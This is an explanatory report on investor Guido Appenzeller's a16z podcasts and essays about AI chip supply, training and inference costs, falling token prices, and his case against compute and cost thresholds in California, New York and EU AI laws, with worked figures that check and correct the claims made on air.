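# Guido Appenzeller's talks and podcasts on AI infrastructure, risk and regulation

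## Who Appenzeller is, where he spoke, and the laws under debate

Guido Appenzeller is an engineer, company founder and investor at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Since 2023 he has spoken on the firm's podcasts about the chips behind AI models, the price of computing, models that anyone can download, and the laws that US states and the European Union have written for AI developers. He criticizes those laws, arguing that singling out models by how much computing or money went into them will burden startups without making anyone safer, and that the law should address how people use AI. Supporters of such laws reply that new dangers will most likely appear first in the largest models, which only a few companies build.

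### Career and financial interest

Appenzeller has a degree in physics from Karlsruhe and a doctorate from Stanford, where he was a consulting assistant professor from 2008 to 2010, according to his official a16z biography, *Guido Appenzeller*. At Stanford he headed the Clean Slate Lab, a research group, and led the team that developed version 1.0 of OpenFlow, according to his ONUG speaker profile, *Guido Appenzeller*. OpenFlow is a standard that lets one central program control where many network switches send traffic. Before OpenFlow, each switch relied on its manufacturer's own software for this. He also co-founded two companies, serving as chief technology officer of Voltage Security, a data-protection firm that HP later bought, and chief executive of Big Switch Networks, a networking firm that Arista later bought.

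He went from Big Switch to VMware to work on its network software, NSX. Martin Casado was already a senior vice president there, according to CRN's *VMware Hires Another Big Name Exec For NSX Software-Defined Networking Team*. Appenzeller was later chief product officer at Yubico, which makes physical keys for logging in to computers, and chief technology officer of Intel's Data Platforms Group. He now works with Casado again at a16z, where Casado is a general partner and leads infrastructure investing. Appenzeller's career has given him first-hand knowledge of chips, data centres and young companies, but no special authority on biological weapons or on whether people could lose control of AI systems, both of which he has given views on.

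Appenzeller acknowledges his financial stake in the policy debate. "I'm on the investment side, so invest in these small startups," he told Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, where he sets out most of his views on regulation. He described a typical startup as perhaps seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, who spend a good part of a16z's money on computing. Writing an impact report or hiring an auditor to comply with a rule takes time and money, which lowers the value of a16z's stake in the company. His position also gives him access to board meetings where founders decide whether to enter a regulated market, and he reports that some have put off expanding to Europe. But he seldom names the companies, so listeners can't check these accounts.

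### Where he spoke

Appenzeller's earliest main appearances are three conversations in the summer of 2023 with Steph Smith, then host of the a16z podcast. *AI Hardware, Explained* (Smith and Appenzeller, 2023) introduces AI chips, *Chasing Silicon* (2023) covers their shortage, and *The True Cost of Compute* (2023) covers the price of training a model.

Two years later he returned to the chip market in two episodes with Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The first is *Dylan Patel* (Patel, Price-Wright and colleagues, 2025). The second, a16z's *Dylan Patel on the AI Chip Race* (2025), was recorded after Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Open models are a main subject of a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), a rerun of a conversation with Beyang Liu, chief technology officer of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph. The conversation with Perault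 is dated 3 December 2025 in a16z's podcast listing.

| Date | Episode | With | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2023 | *AI Hardware, Explained* | Steph Smith | What AI chips are and who makes them |
| 2 August 2023 | *Chasing Silicon* | Steph Smith | Scarce chips; renting or owning them |
| 7 August 2023 | *The True Cost of Compute* | Steph Smith | What it costs to train a model |
| 19 August 2025 | *Dylan Patel* | Dylan Patel, Erin Price-Wright, Erik Torenberg | Nvidia's rivals, power supply, export controls |
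| 22 September 2025 | *Dylan Patel on the AI Chip Race* | Dylan Patel, Sarah Wang, Erik Torenberg | Nvidia and Intel; US limits on chips for China |
| November 2025; rerun 20 January 2026 | *From Code Search to AI Agents* | Beyang Liu, Martin Casado | Coding agents and Chinese open models |
| 3 December 2025 | *What Counts as an AI Startup?* | Matt Perault | How AI laws should separate small developers from large |

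His other appearances have mostly been about products and markets. *Open Models and Maturation* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, 2024) covers the state of the AI business 18 months after ChatGPT came out. In a16z's *Data Management for Enterprise LLMs* (2025), he and George Fraser, head of the data company Fivetran, discussed how large firms should prepare their data for language models. *Who's Coding Now?* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2025) is about AI in software development. In March 2026 he joined Yoko Li and Joel de la Garza for an a16z episode on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and the problems it causes for identity checks and permissions online. Later that year a16z released his conversation about semiconductors with his colleague Raghu Raghuram and former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger.

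All of these are a16z productions. GOTO's *Guido Appenzeller*, a speaker profile on the conference organiser's site, describes him as a special advisor to a16z but lists no talk, and web searches turn up no AI appearance outside the firm's own channels. On regulation, his interviewer, Perault, was a colleague with the same stake in the answer. Perault put the lawmakers' case to him fairly several times, but no one who holds that view was there to follow up.

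### The technical terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training means computing the weights from data, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. Appenzeller gives the example of a startup that adapts a general model to legal texts. The startup can do this on its own if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. Speakers on the podcasts mostly call such models "open source", although many of the developers don't release the training data.

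Several laws measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train it. Engineers often write FLOP for these operations. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it does per second. According to Appenzeller, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (a GPU), can do about four quadrillion (4 × 10^15) operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 79 years to reach 10^25 operations, and a thousand would need about a month. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

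Lawmakers chose this measure because capability has tended to rise with it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that models become more capable as developers train them with more data, parameters and computing, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws", and that some of the new capabilities could be catastrophic without safeguards. Developers can also estimate the total computing before training begins, while they can't test what the finished model is able to do until afterward.

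### The laws under debate

The table covers the five measures that come up in these arguments. New York's has two rows because it changed so much before the governor signed it.

| Measure | Where the line falls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations: regulators presume "systemic risk" and extra duties follow | Duties for these models began to apply in August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences: developer must report to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
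| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost, with a lower line for fine-tuning | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only if the developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million | Newsom signed it in September 2025; it took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost; $5 million for a model distilled from one of that size | Passed in June 2025, then renegotiated with the governor |
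| New York RAISE Act, as enacted | More than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million in place of the cost test | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 |

The two California bills differ in whom they cover and what they require. SB 1047 would have required safeguards against the use of AI for automated crime, chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to its sponsor's summary in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. SB 53 is a disclosure law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers, as Wiener's office explained when the bill passed.

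In 2024 every existing model fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post in favour of SB 1047, pointed out that the bill would not have covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Opponents objected more to the bill's approach than to the threshold. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it a fundamental mistake to regulate the technology rather than its applications. Appenzeller made a similar argument the following year. Newsom gave a related reason in his veto message, which said the bill would have missed small, specialised models that might prove as dangerous as large ones.

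The figures that Appenzeller and Perault gave on air do not match the table. Appenzeller gave "10 to the 23 or something like that" as an example of a threshold for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Perault replied that the EU AI Act used this threshold and that the Biden administration's order had a similar one, and Appenzeller added that a California draft had once had the same one. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher than that, and the general threshold in the order and in SB 1047 is 1,000 times higher. The order did use 10^23 as its threshold for biological models, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use it as a rough sign that a model counts as "general-purpose" at all, a status with much lighter duties. The difference matters for any argument about how soon ordinary developers will cross the threshold, because one H100 at full speed would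 reach 10^23 operations in under ten months but would need almost eight centuries to reach 10^26.

Appenzeller mentioned a company with tens of employees that had reached a yearly sales rate of $500 million after about 15 months. Perault concluded that SB 53 would put it in the same compliance category as Google and Microsoft. Under the law's text, that is true only if the company has also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

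### Who said what for a16z

Much of what people attribute to a16z on AI law came from Appenzeller's colleagues, most clearly in the firm's campaign against SB 1047. Anjney Midha, then a general partner, and Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm, presented the bill to listeners in *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024) in June 2024, two weeks after the state senate passed it 32 to 1. In the edited transcript, a16z's *SB 1047*, Midha called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" because small companies lack the large legal teams that big ones have, and predicted that most startups would leave the state or the country. After the veto, Martin Casado urged lawmakers in a Fortune commentary, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (Casado, 2024), to base policy on evidence rather than "existential angst".

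Web searches find no statement by Appenzeller that mentions SB 1047 by name, though they cover posts on X poorly. The closest is his passing remark to Perault about a draft in California. Anyone who quotes him as an opponent of the bill is inferring this from his general comments about thresholds, made more than a year later.

"Little Tech", a16z's name for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies, is a second source of confusion. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) set out the firm's programme under that name; Collin McCune is its head of government affairs. Some podcast summaries list Appenzeller as the host, but in a16z's transcript Erik Torenberg welcomes the two guests. Perault also defended the firm's position on thresholds to an outside interviewer in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Casado, Perault and Jai Ramaswamy,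 the chief legal and policy officer, make the firm's fullest argument for regulating the use of AI and not its development in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*

Appenzeller's contribution to the policy debate is narrower. It consists mainly of an essay, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), and the December conversation that followed from it. There, Appenzeller covered the engineering: how fast chips improve, how startups build on other people's models, and why a small model can be good at one task. Perault supplied most of the legal detail, including the New York figures, and summed up the policy as a choice between regulating development and regulating harmful use. Appenzeller replied that this made "a lot of sense" to him and added his own examples.

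The firm's publicity makes stronger claims than either of them. a16z advertised the rerun of the Liu episode with the blurb writer's own line that Chinese models "should terrify Washington". Under its episodes, a16z states that the views are those of the individual speakers, not the firm, and that it may hold investments in the companies they discuss.

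## What he said about the cost and supply of AI computing

Appenzeller's 2023 podcast series with Steph Smith rests on the claim that AI was an exception to the usual diminishing returns on research spending, because more computing directly made a better model. a16z set out the claim in a companion article, *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute*, with cloud prices from April 2023. He used the same formulas and much the same figures on the podcast.

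### Why AI runs on GPUs, and who could get them

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text (about four characters each in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). For every token, the model multiplies each of its weights by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, needs about 350 billion operations per token. Sorting a database of a million entries takes far less work, roughly 20 million comparisons.

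An ordinary processor core does one or two operations per cycle and runs at about three billion cycles a second. By a16z's estimate, a single core would need 32 hours to process a GPT-3 request of about 1,000 tokens and generate an answer of the same length. But most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with many cores can do many of them at once. Nvidia's A100, which most developers were using for training in early 2023, has hundreds of cores built to multiply small blocks of numbers. In theory, it could finish the same request in about a second.

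These chips were scarce. a16z had heard from "reputable sources" that demand was ten times supply, but this is hearsay. It also reported that many AI companies had put more than 80% of the money they had raised into computing. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read post on the chip market, independently supports the claim of a shortage, but not the factor of ten. According to the post, it seemed as of August 2023 that GPU supply might be holding AI back.

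Many startups found more chips at small specialist clouds than at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose existing customers used up much of their capacity. In 2023 the newest chips usually went to customers who would commit for more than a year, and the hourly price of an A100 differed almost fourfold between providers. Nvidia had decided to supply the specialist clouds too, partly, in a16z's view, to avoid depending on a few big buyers that also compete with it. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel explains why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since gone further and is helping to finance such clouds.

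a16z advised most startups to rent. A company could begin with a hosted model, paying OpenAI or another provider per request, and some with more than $50 million in yearly revenue had never needed anything else. Companies whose product was the model itself had to run their own on rented GPUs. Building a data centre typically paid off only for those spending more than $50 million a year on infrastructure, or for those that needed unusual hardware or could find no cloud in an acceptable country.

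Cheap consumer chips were a poor way around the shortage. Two of Nvidia's RTX 3080 Ti gaming cards had about the raw speed of one A100 but drew 700 watts, compared with the A100's 300. Over three years that added about $1,000 in electricity, nearly doubling the cost of the cards. In the third episode, Smith and Appenzeller also discussed how dividing training among many weak chips takes so much coordination that it can cancel the saving. Inference is easier to divide, and some image models ran well on gaming cards.

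### What a training run costs

Training takes more arithmetic per token than inference. The model first processes a token as usual, at two operations per weight. A second pass then works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes four more. The total is therefore about

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations. An A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the training would take about 280,000 chip-hours, which is 32 years on one chip or 12 days on a thousand. a16z put the cost at $560,000, which implies a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. On the podcast, Appenzeller put it at roughly half a million dollars.

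Real runs cost more, because the cores spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from the chip's memory, which is often slower than the arithmetic. GPT-3 is also too big for one chip. Its weights fill 700 gigabytes if each is a 32-bit number, and training needs another 1.4 terabytes for intermediate values, at 8 bytes per weight. Engineers have to split the model across many GPUs, which must keep exchanging updated weights over a network. Appenzeller said a naive program uses less than 10% of a chip's peak speed. At 10%, the GPT-3 run would take 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. A well-tuned program that reached 40% would cut the cost to $1.4 million.

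A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number has, since halving the bits often doubles it. So the A100's 312 trillion operations a second and the four quadrillion that Appenzeller quoted for the H100 are not directly comparable.

Developers also pay for experiments and repeated runs. Appenzeller said the full cost of a large model could reach tens of millions of dollars, but he thought a well-funded startup could afford it. That was fair for a model of GPT-3's size. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would cost almost $180 million by the same method, assuming A100s running at full speed.

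He also expected training costs to level off or fall, because chips were getting faster and developers were running out of text. a16z doubted that anyone could assemble a body of human-made text ten times larger than those already in use. But the limit on text hasn't kept the best models small. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, partly because the models were getting bigger and doing more reasoning before they answered.

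### The dispute with David Cahn

In 2023 David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, argued that the AI industry was far from earning back what it spent on computing. He doubled Nvidia's GPU sales of about $50 billion a year to cover the cost of running the chips, which he described as energy. He then doubled the result again so that the companies using the chips could make a 50% margin. By this estimate, the industry needed $200 billion of AI revenue, but even on generous assumptions he could see only about $75 billion coming.

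Appenzeller answered in a Twitter thread, which Ben's Bites' *a16z investor* summarises. He argued that Cahn had confused different financial measures, greatly overstated the cost of electricity, and underestimated how far AI would spread.

The first objection is partly right. A company pays for a chip once but earns from it for years, so Cahn's $200 billion is the revenue needed over the chip's lifetime. Over five years, that comes to $40 billion a year, well under the $75 billion expected. But Nvidia sells new chips every year. If sales held steady at $50 billion a year, by the fifth year customers would be paying off five years' worth of chips at once and would need $200 billion a year in revenue. Demand would still have to grow, but it would have more time to do so.

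Appenzeller was right about electricity. He estimated that it would cost $0.15 over five years for each dollar spent on hardware, while Cahn had assumed a full dollar. A 700-watt chip running nonstop for five years uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours, which costs $3,070 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the price in a16z's article. Adding 50% for cooling and the rest of the server brings the total to $4,600, or $0.15 per dollar of hardware if the chip costs $30,000. Electricity would have to cost about $0.65 per kilowatt-hour for Cahn's figure to be correct.

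The correction narrows Cahn's gap but doesn't close it. With running costs of $0.15 per dollar spent on GPUs, the revenue needed falls from $200 billion to $115 billion, still $40 billion more than he could find. Electricity is also only part of the cost of running a chip. When Cahn repeated the exercise in June 2024, he treated GPUs as half the cost of a data centre, with energy, buildings and backup generators in the other half. With Nvidia's sales much higher by then, he put the revenue needed at $600 billion.

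Appenzeller cared most about his third objection. He expected AI to become part of every product that contains software, and $50 billion is only 1% of the roughly $5 trillion the world spends on IT each year. He also thought Cahn was looking for the revenue in the wrong place. He pointed out that companies spend more than $200 billion a year on networking equipment, yet nobody expects $800 billion of "networking software" sales to match. Google uses its network to sell advertising, and the income appears as advertising revenue. The analogy is sound, but it makes his position hard to test, because if the returns on AI can appear anywhere in any company's accounts, no total for AI revenue could prove him wrong.

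Spending has since grown far beyond the sums they were arguing about. In *Midnight Capital*, an investor interviewed by The Transcript Desk put the 2026 capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at around $700 billion and expected a trillion or more in 2027. Not all of the $700 billion is for AI, but it equals 14% of Appenzeller's $5 trillion figure for the world's IT budget, so he could no longer call it small by comparison. Cahn's first doubling isn't needed here because the $700 billion already includes buildings. The rest of his method implies that these companies and their customers would need to earn $1.4 trillion over the life of the 2026 purchases.

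The evidence on demand favours Appenzeller so far. The same investor reported yearly growth of more than 30% at Amazon's cloud business and 65% at Google's. Dylan Patel argued in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, whereas in a glut old chips would lose value quickly. Casado made a similar case on The a16z Show, saying "There's no dark GPUs", an allusion to the "dark" fibre-optic cable that lay unused after the dotcom boom. But chips can be in constant use without being profitable. Startups pay for much of their computing with investors' money, some of it a16z's, and this demand will last only as long as investors keep funding it. Cahn's warning about excess capacity has not come true, but his question about returns is still open.

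### LLMflation

Appenzeller's best-known contribution on costs, *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), examines how the cost of inference at a fixed level of quality changes over time. "LLMflation" combines "LLM" (large language model) with "inflation" and refers to the growing number of tokens a customer gets for the same money.

He measured quality by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. He used the Internet Archive to collect old price lists for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and for Meta's open-weight Llama models, which other companies host. Where a provider charged different prices for input and output, he averaged them. For each month, he then found the cheapest model that scored at least 42.

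In November 2021 only GPT-3 could do this, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest model that could was Llama 3.2 3B, with three billion weights, at $0.06. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or 10 times per year. The price of a model scoring 83, which GPT-4 first did in March 2023, had fallen by a factor of 62 in 20 months, or about 12 times per year.

He gave six causes:

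- GPUs did more work per dollar.
- Models used shorter numbers, with 4 bits expected to replace 16.
- Better software needed less computing and moved less data.
- Developers trained small models on far more text, until one with a billion weights could beat a 175-billion-weight model from three years before.
- Developers had learned to improve models after the main training.
- Open-weight models let many companies compete to host the same product, which cut profit margins.

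Appenzeller acknowledged that developers may have trained some models on the exam questions, which would inflate their scores and make the price seem to fall faster. He also warned that the decline might slow, because some of its causes, such as the use of shorter numbers in calculations, may not continue. Another weakness is that his longer series begins when only one company had a qualifying product, so part of the fall reflects the arrival of competitors, which can happen only once. The qualifying score of 42 is also low for an exam on which guessing earns 25.

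Independent studies confirm that AI prices are falling, but their estimates of the rate differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) documented a roughly 600-fold drop in token prices between 2020 and 2026, or about threefold a year, but found much slower declines within each price tier.

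| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model with an MMLU score of 42 | 10× |
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model with an MMLU score of 83 | About 12× |
| Epoch AI | Set scores on six benchmarks | 9× to 900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Set scores in knowledge, reasoning, maths and software | 5× to 10× |
| Du | Economy-tier models (price halves every 1.10 years) | About 1.9× |
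| Du | Mid-tier models (price halves every 1.55 years) | About 1.6× |

Du's tier figures are lower mainly because they track the price of a tier, whose models improve from year to year, rather than the price of a fixed level of quality. A customer who always buys the current mid-tier model pays somewhat less each year and gets a better model, while one who is content with the quality of three years ago saves far more. Appenzeller's tenfold rule describes the second customer and is reasonably accurate as a round figure.

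The fall in prices that Appenzeller measured is a poor guide to technical progress, though. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They found that the remaining improvement was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives another reason why prices fall faster than methods improve: developers can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. They can do this by training a small model on extra text or by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. Cutting the computing for inference tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing for training. Higher spending on training therefore offset some of the saving that Appenzeller measured.

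Prices were still falling quickly in the autumn of 2026. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a guide for founders, OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol in September as nearly matching its GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5, which came out a year earlier.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

A customer's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of tokens has been growing fast. If the price falls tenfold while a task comes to need 50 times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much. In 2024, Appenzeller remarked that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. He did not add that o1 reasons at length before it answers and that customers pay for those tokens too, so a single answer could cost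 many times more than one from GPT-3.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, increase the number further. In *The Growing Cost of Intelligence (Part I)*, a 2026 newsletter, Mu notes that an agent can set off thousands of reasoning steps in seconds, while data centres take years to finance and build, so he or she expects AI costs to stay high in the short to medium term. Appenzeller's essay is compatible with that forecast. He claimed that cheaper tokens would make new uses worthwhile, such as processing every word a person says in a year for about $2, and new uses add to total spending.

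### Nvidia's rivals and the next shortage

In August 2025 Patel and colleagues discussed what it would take to catch Nvidia, whether custom chips from Google, Amazon and Meta could reshape the market, and how power and cooling limit new data centres. a16z's notes on the episode summarise its main point as "simply copying NVIDIA won't work". The notes don't attribute this or any other view to Appenzeller, so it would be a mistake to quote Patel's analysis as his.

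The 2023 article is a better guide to the position Appenzeller worked from. At the time, a few companies were trying Google's TPU, a chip designed for AI, and Intel's Gaudi 2. a16z warned that a model's speed on such chips often depends on whether someone has adapted the software to them, and advised buyers to run a trial first. The warning has held up. Patel explained in the Sequoia Capital interview that the Chinese company DeepSeek had designed its model around Nvidia's Hopper chips, so it runs poorly on TPUs, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suit different hardware.

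a16z now sees an opening for specialists. In an article on Etched, a startup that makes chips only for inference, a16z argued that the cloud companies' chips serve their own workloads and that a customer can rent a TPU but not buy one. This is the firm's case for a young company, and Appenzeller's name is not attached to it.

a16z's 2023 forecast that the GPU shortage would not end soon was correct, though the scarce part has kept changing. Patel, as Longport reported in March 2026, named advanced chip packaging as the first limit, followed by power and then data centres, and said that the limit was now returning to chip manufacturing. An investor at William Blair described memory as the tightest supply in 2026, with prices for ordinary memory chips doubling or even tripling in the first half of the year.

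Patel said in his 2026 interview that expanding the US electricity supply for new data centres would not be a problem. But Mu reported that half of the US data centres planned for the year were likely to be late, citing slow deliveries of electrical equipment and fourteen states that were considering bans or pauses on construction. Both could be right, because a country can have enough generating capacity overall while individual sites wait years for a connection or a permit. More expensive memory and late data centres both work against cheaper hardware, the first cause on Appenzeller's LLMflation list, so more of any further fall in prices would have to come from software and smaller models.

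## His case against compute and training-cost thresholds

The May 2025 essay grew out of a question lawmakers kept asking Perault about how to exempt startups from bills that weren't intended for them. Perault took the question to Appenzeller, and the two judged each kind of threshold by how well it separates small companies from large ones. Lawmakers also wanted thresholds to identify the models most likely to be dangerous. Much of the dispute arises because a threshold can work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

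### The "time bomb"

Appenzeller's first argument is that chips keep getting faster, so a number of operations that looks enormous today will one day be ordinary. He told Perault in the a16z conversation that any fixed number in a law is therefore "just a time bomb". By his figures, Intel's first processor did about 100,000 operations a second, an AI chip from ten years ago did about four trillion, and an H100 does about four quadrillion. Eventually a hobbyist could train a "frontier" model on a laptop, and people would either ignore the law or train abroad.

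Appenzeller said the H100 was roughly 10 million times faster than the Intel chip, which understates his case, since his own figures give 40 billion. He also mistakenly used 10^23 operations as his example of the legal threshold, which makes the problem look much closer than it is. His essay with Perault had correctly given the EU's figure as 10^25.

The thousandfold gain he cites for the past decade also mixes number formats. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 reaches four quadrillion operations a second only with 8-bit numbers and when it can skip some of the zeros. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, it does about one quadrillion. The figure of four trillion from ten years ago was for 32-bit numbers. Comparing 32-bit training then with 16-bit training now gives a gain of about 250-fold. Shorter numbers do speed up training, but developers can't keep halving their length for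 long.

The table shows how long one chip at full speed would need for 10^26 operations if progress continued at either rate.

| Assumption | Today | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller's speed, rising 1,000-fold a decade | 790 years | 290 days | 7 hours |
| 16-bit speed, rising 250-fold a decade | 3,200 years | 13 years | 19 days |

Under either assumption, he is right about the direction of the trend, but a single chip won't reach the threshold for another one to two decades. Companies with many chips will reach it much sooner.

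The argument is also weaker against a threshold with a second test. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that SB 1047 covered a model only if it took 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million, adjusted for inflation. If faster chips brought the cost of 10^26 operations below that amount, the bill would stop covering models of that size without an amendment, and it would never cover Appenzeller's hobbyist. The revenue tests in California and New York likewise keep the heaviest duties away from hobbyists. The EU's threshold has no second test, so his objection fits it best.

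In a reply signed by Ramaswamy, a16z (2024) compared compute thresholds to US export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" using speed limits that a modern smartphone would exceed. It's a good example of a threshold becoming outdated, although the government raised those limits several times as computers improved. The letter also cited Epoch AI's counts of models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which rose from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023.

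Another of the letter's figures doesn't support its case. The letter said that at least three existing models exceeded SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to computing used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The three models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, were not fine-tuned versions of covered models, so the threshold would not have applied to them.

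### Whether lawmakers can keep up

Appenzeller and Perault acknowledged that lawmakers planned to revise their thresholds, quoting the EU AI Act's statement that its number will be "adjusted over time", but they doubted that any regulator could keep up with AI. Their example was a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models were above that size. The proposal never became law and counted parameters, not operations, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

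The European Commission can update the EU's threshold fairly quickly because it doesn't need a new act of parliament. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

SB 1047 would also have let officials update its compute threshold. In the version Wiener defended in July 2024, a new Frontier Model Division could change the 10^26 figure after 2027. a16z objected that nothing limited the division's discretion, so it might extend the bill to more startups. A later text of the bill called for new regulations every year, with a separate board to approve them. The firm's two complaints are hard to satisfy together, because limiting an agency's discretion by making it wait for the legislature would slow updates.

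SB 53 adopted a slower process for updating its scope. Amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust who falls under the bill, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which the legislature can adopt or ignore. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), interprets this as a response to the risk that faster computing will widen the law's scope. The law requires a yearly review of the threshold, but Appenzeller's doubt about speed still applies because only the legislature can change it.

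### Whose operations, and whose dollars

Appenzeller's second argument is that a model's training cost can be hard to assign to one company. The average startup in a16z's portfolio that develops a model starts from someone else's, he said. Many people think of training as building a house, with one builder and one bill, which describes the largest laboratories but not these startups. The essay divides training into three phases: pre-training on very large datasets, supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, and reinforcement learning from feedback on the model's outputs. A different company can pay for each phase. If one developer spends $10 million on fine-tuning and relies on $40 million of another's pre-training work, it's unclear whether its model cost $10 million or $50 million.

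Other methods make a model's training cost even harder to work out. Many image generators combine an image-understanding model from OpenAI with a second model that turns noise into a picture. Software such as Mergekit joins parts of several models into a new one. Downloaded weights contain no record of how many operations produced them. Appenzeller compared the problem to working out the budget of Linux, the free operating system that thousands of organisations have contributed to over decades.

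One of the essay's examples is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made it by generating about a million worked answers with a large model of its own and using them to fine-tune Meta's Llama, which has 70 billion weights. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, the research behind the answers cost millions, and all related research and development at DeepSeek and Meta cost close to $1 billion. The lowest figure is optimistic. The run would cost about $750 with 1,000 tokens per answer and A100s running at full speed, but about $9,400 with answers five times as long and chips at 40% of full speed. Even at $9,400, the highest total would be about 100,000 times the lowest.

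The laws remove much of this uncertainty by stating what to count. SB 1047 used the market price of the computing, which leaves out salaries and earlier research. It also treated a company as the developer of a new model if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, and amendments in August 2024 added a minimum cost of $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for the modified version.

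a16z's letter claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. That misreads the bill, whose main duties fell on developers. Startups faced a more indirect cost: a company that must answer for what strangers do with its model has a reason not to release the weights.

SB 53, which was already law when Appenzeller spoke, addresses his question more directly. Under the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "frontier developer" is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. A startup that fine-tunes an open model therefore counts only its own computing. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines supply a substitute figure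 for when the company can't know or estimate the original amount.

Distillation remains a problem for all of these rules, because a model that learns from a frontier model's answers can become very capable with few training operations of its own. New York's legislature tried to address this with a $5 million threshold for distilled models, but a threshold that low would cover many of the startups Appenzeller wants to protect.

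### Small companies with large budgets

Appenzeller said that a couple of PhD students can now raise more than $100 million, and that some startups had reached that much in training costs within their first 12 months, though it sounds to most lawmakers like a sum only a giant could spend. He acknowledged that it depends on the product. A company building a competitive language model will certainly reach $100 million, while one building a music model probably won't for a long time. But the most competitive fields tend to need the most money, so companies are most likely to cross the threshold in the fields where he most wants new ones to enter.

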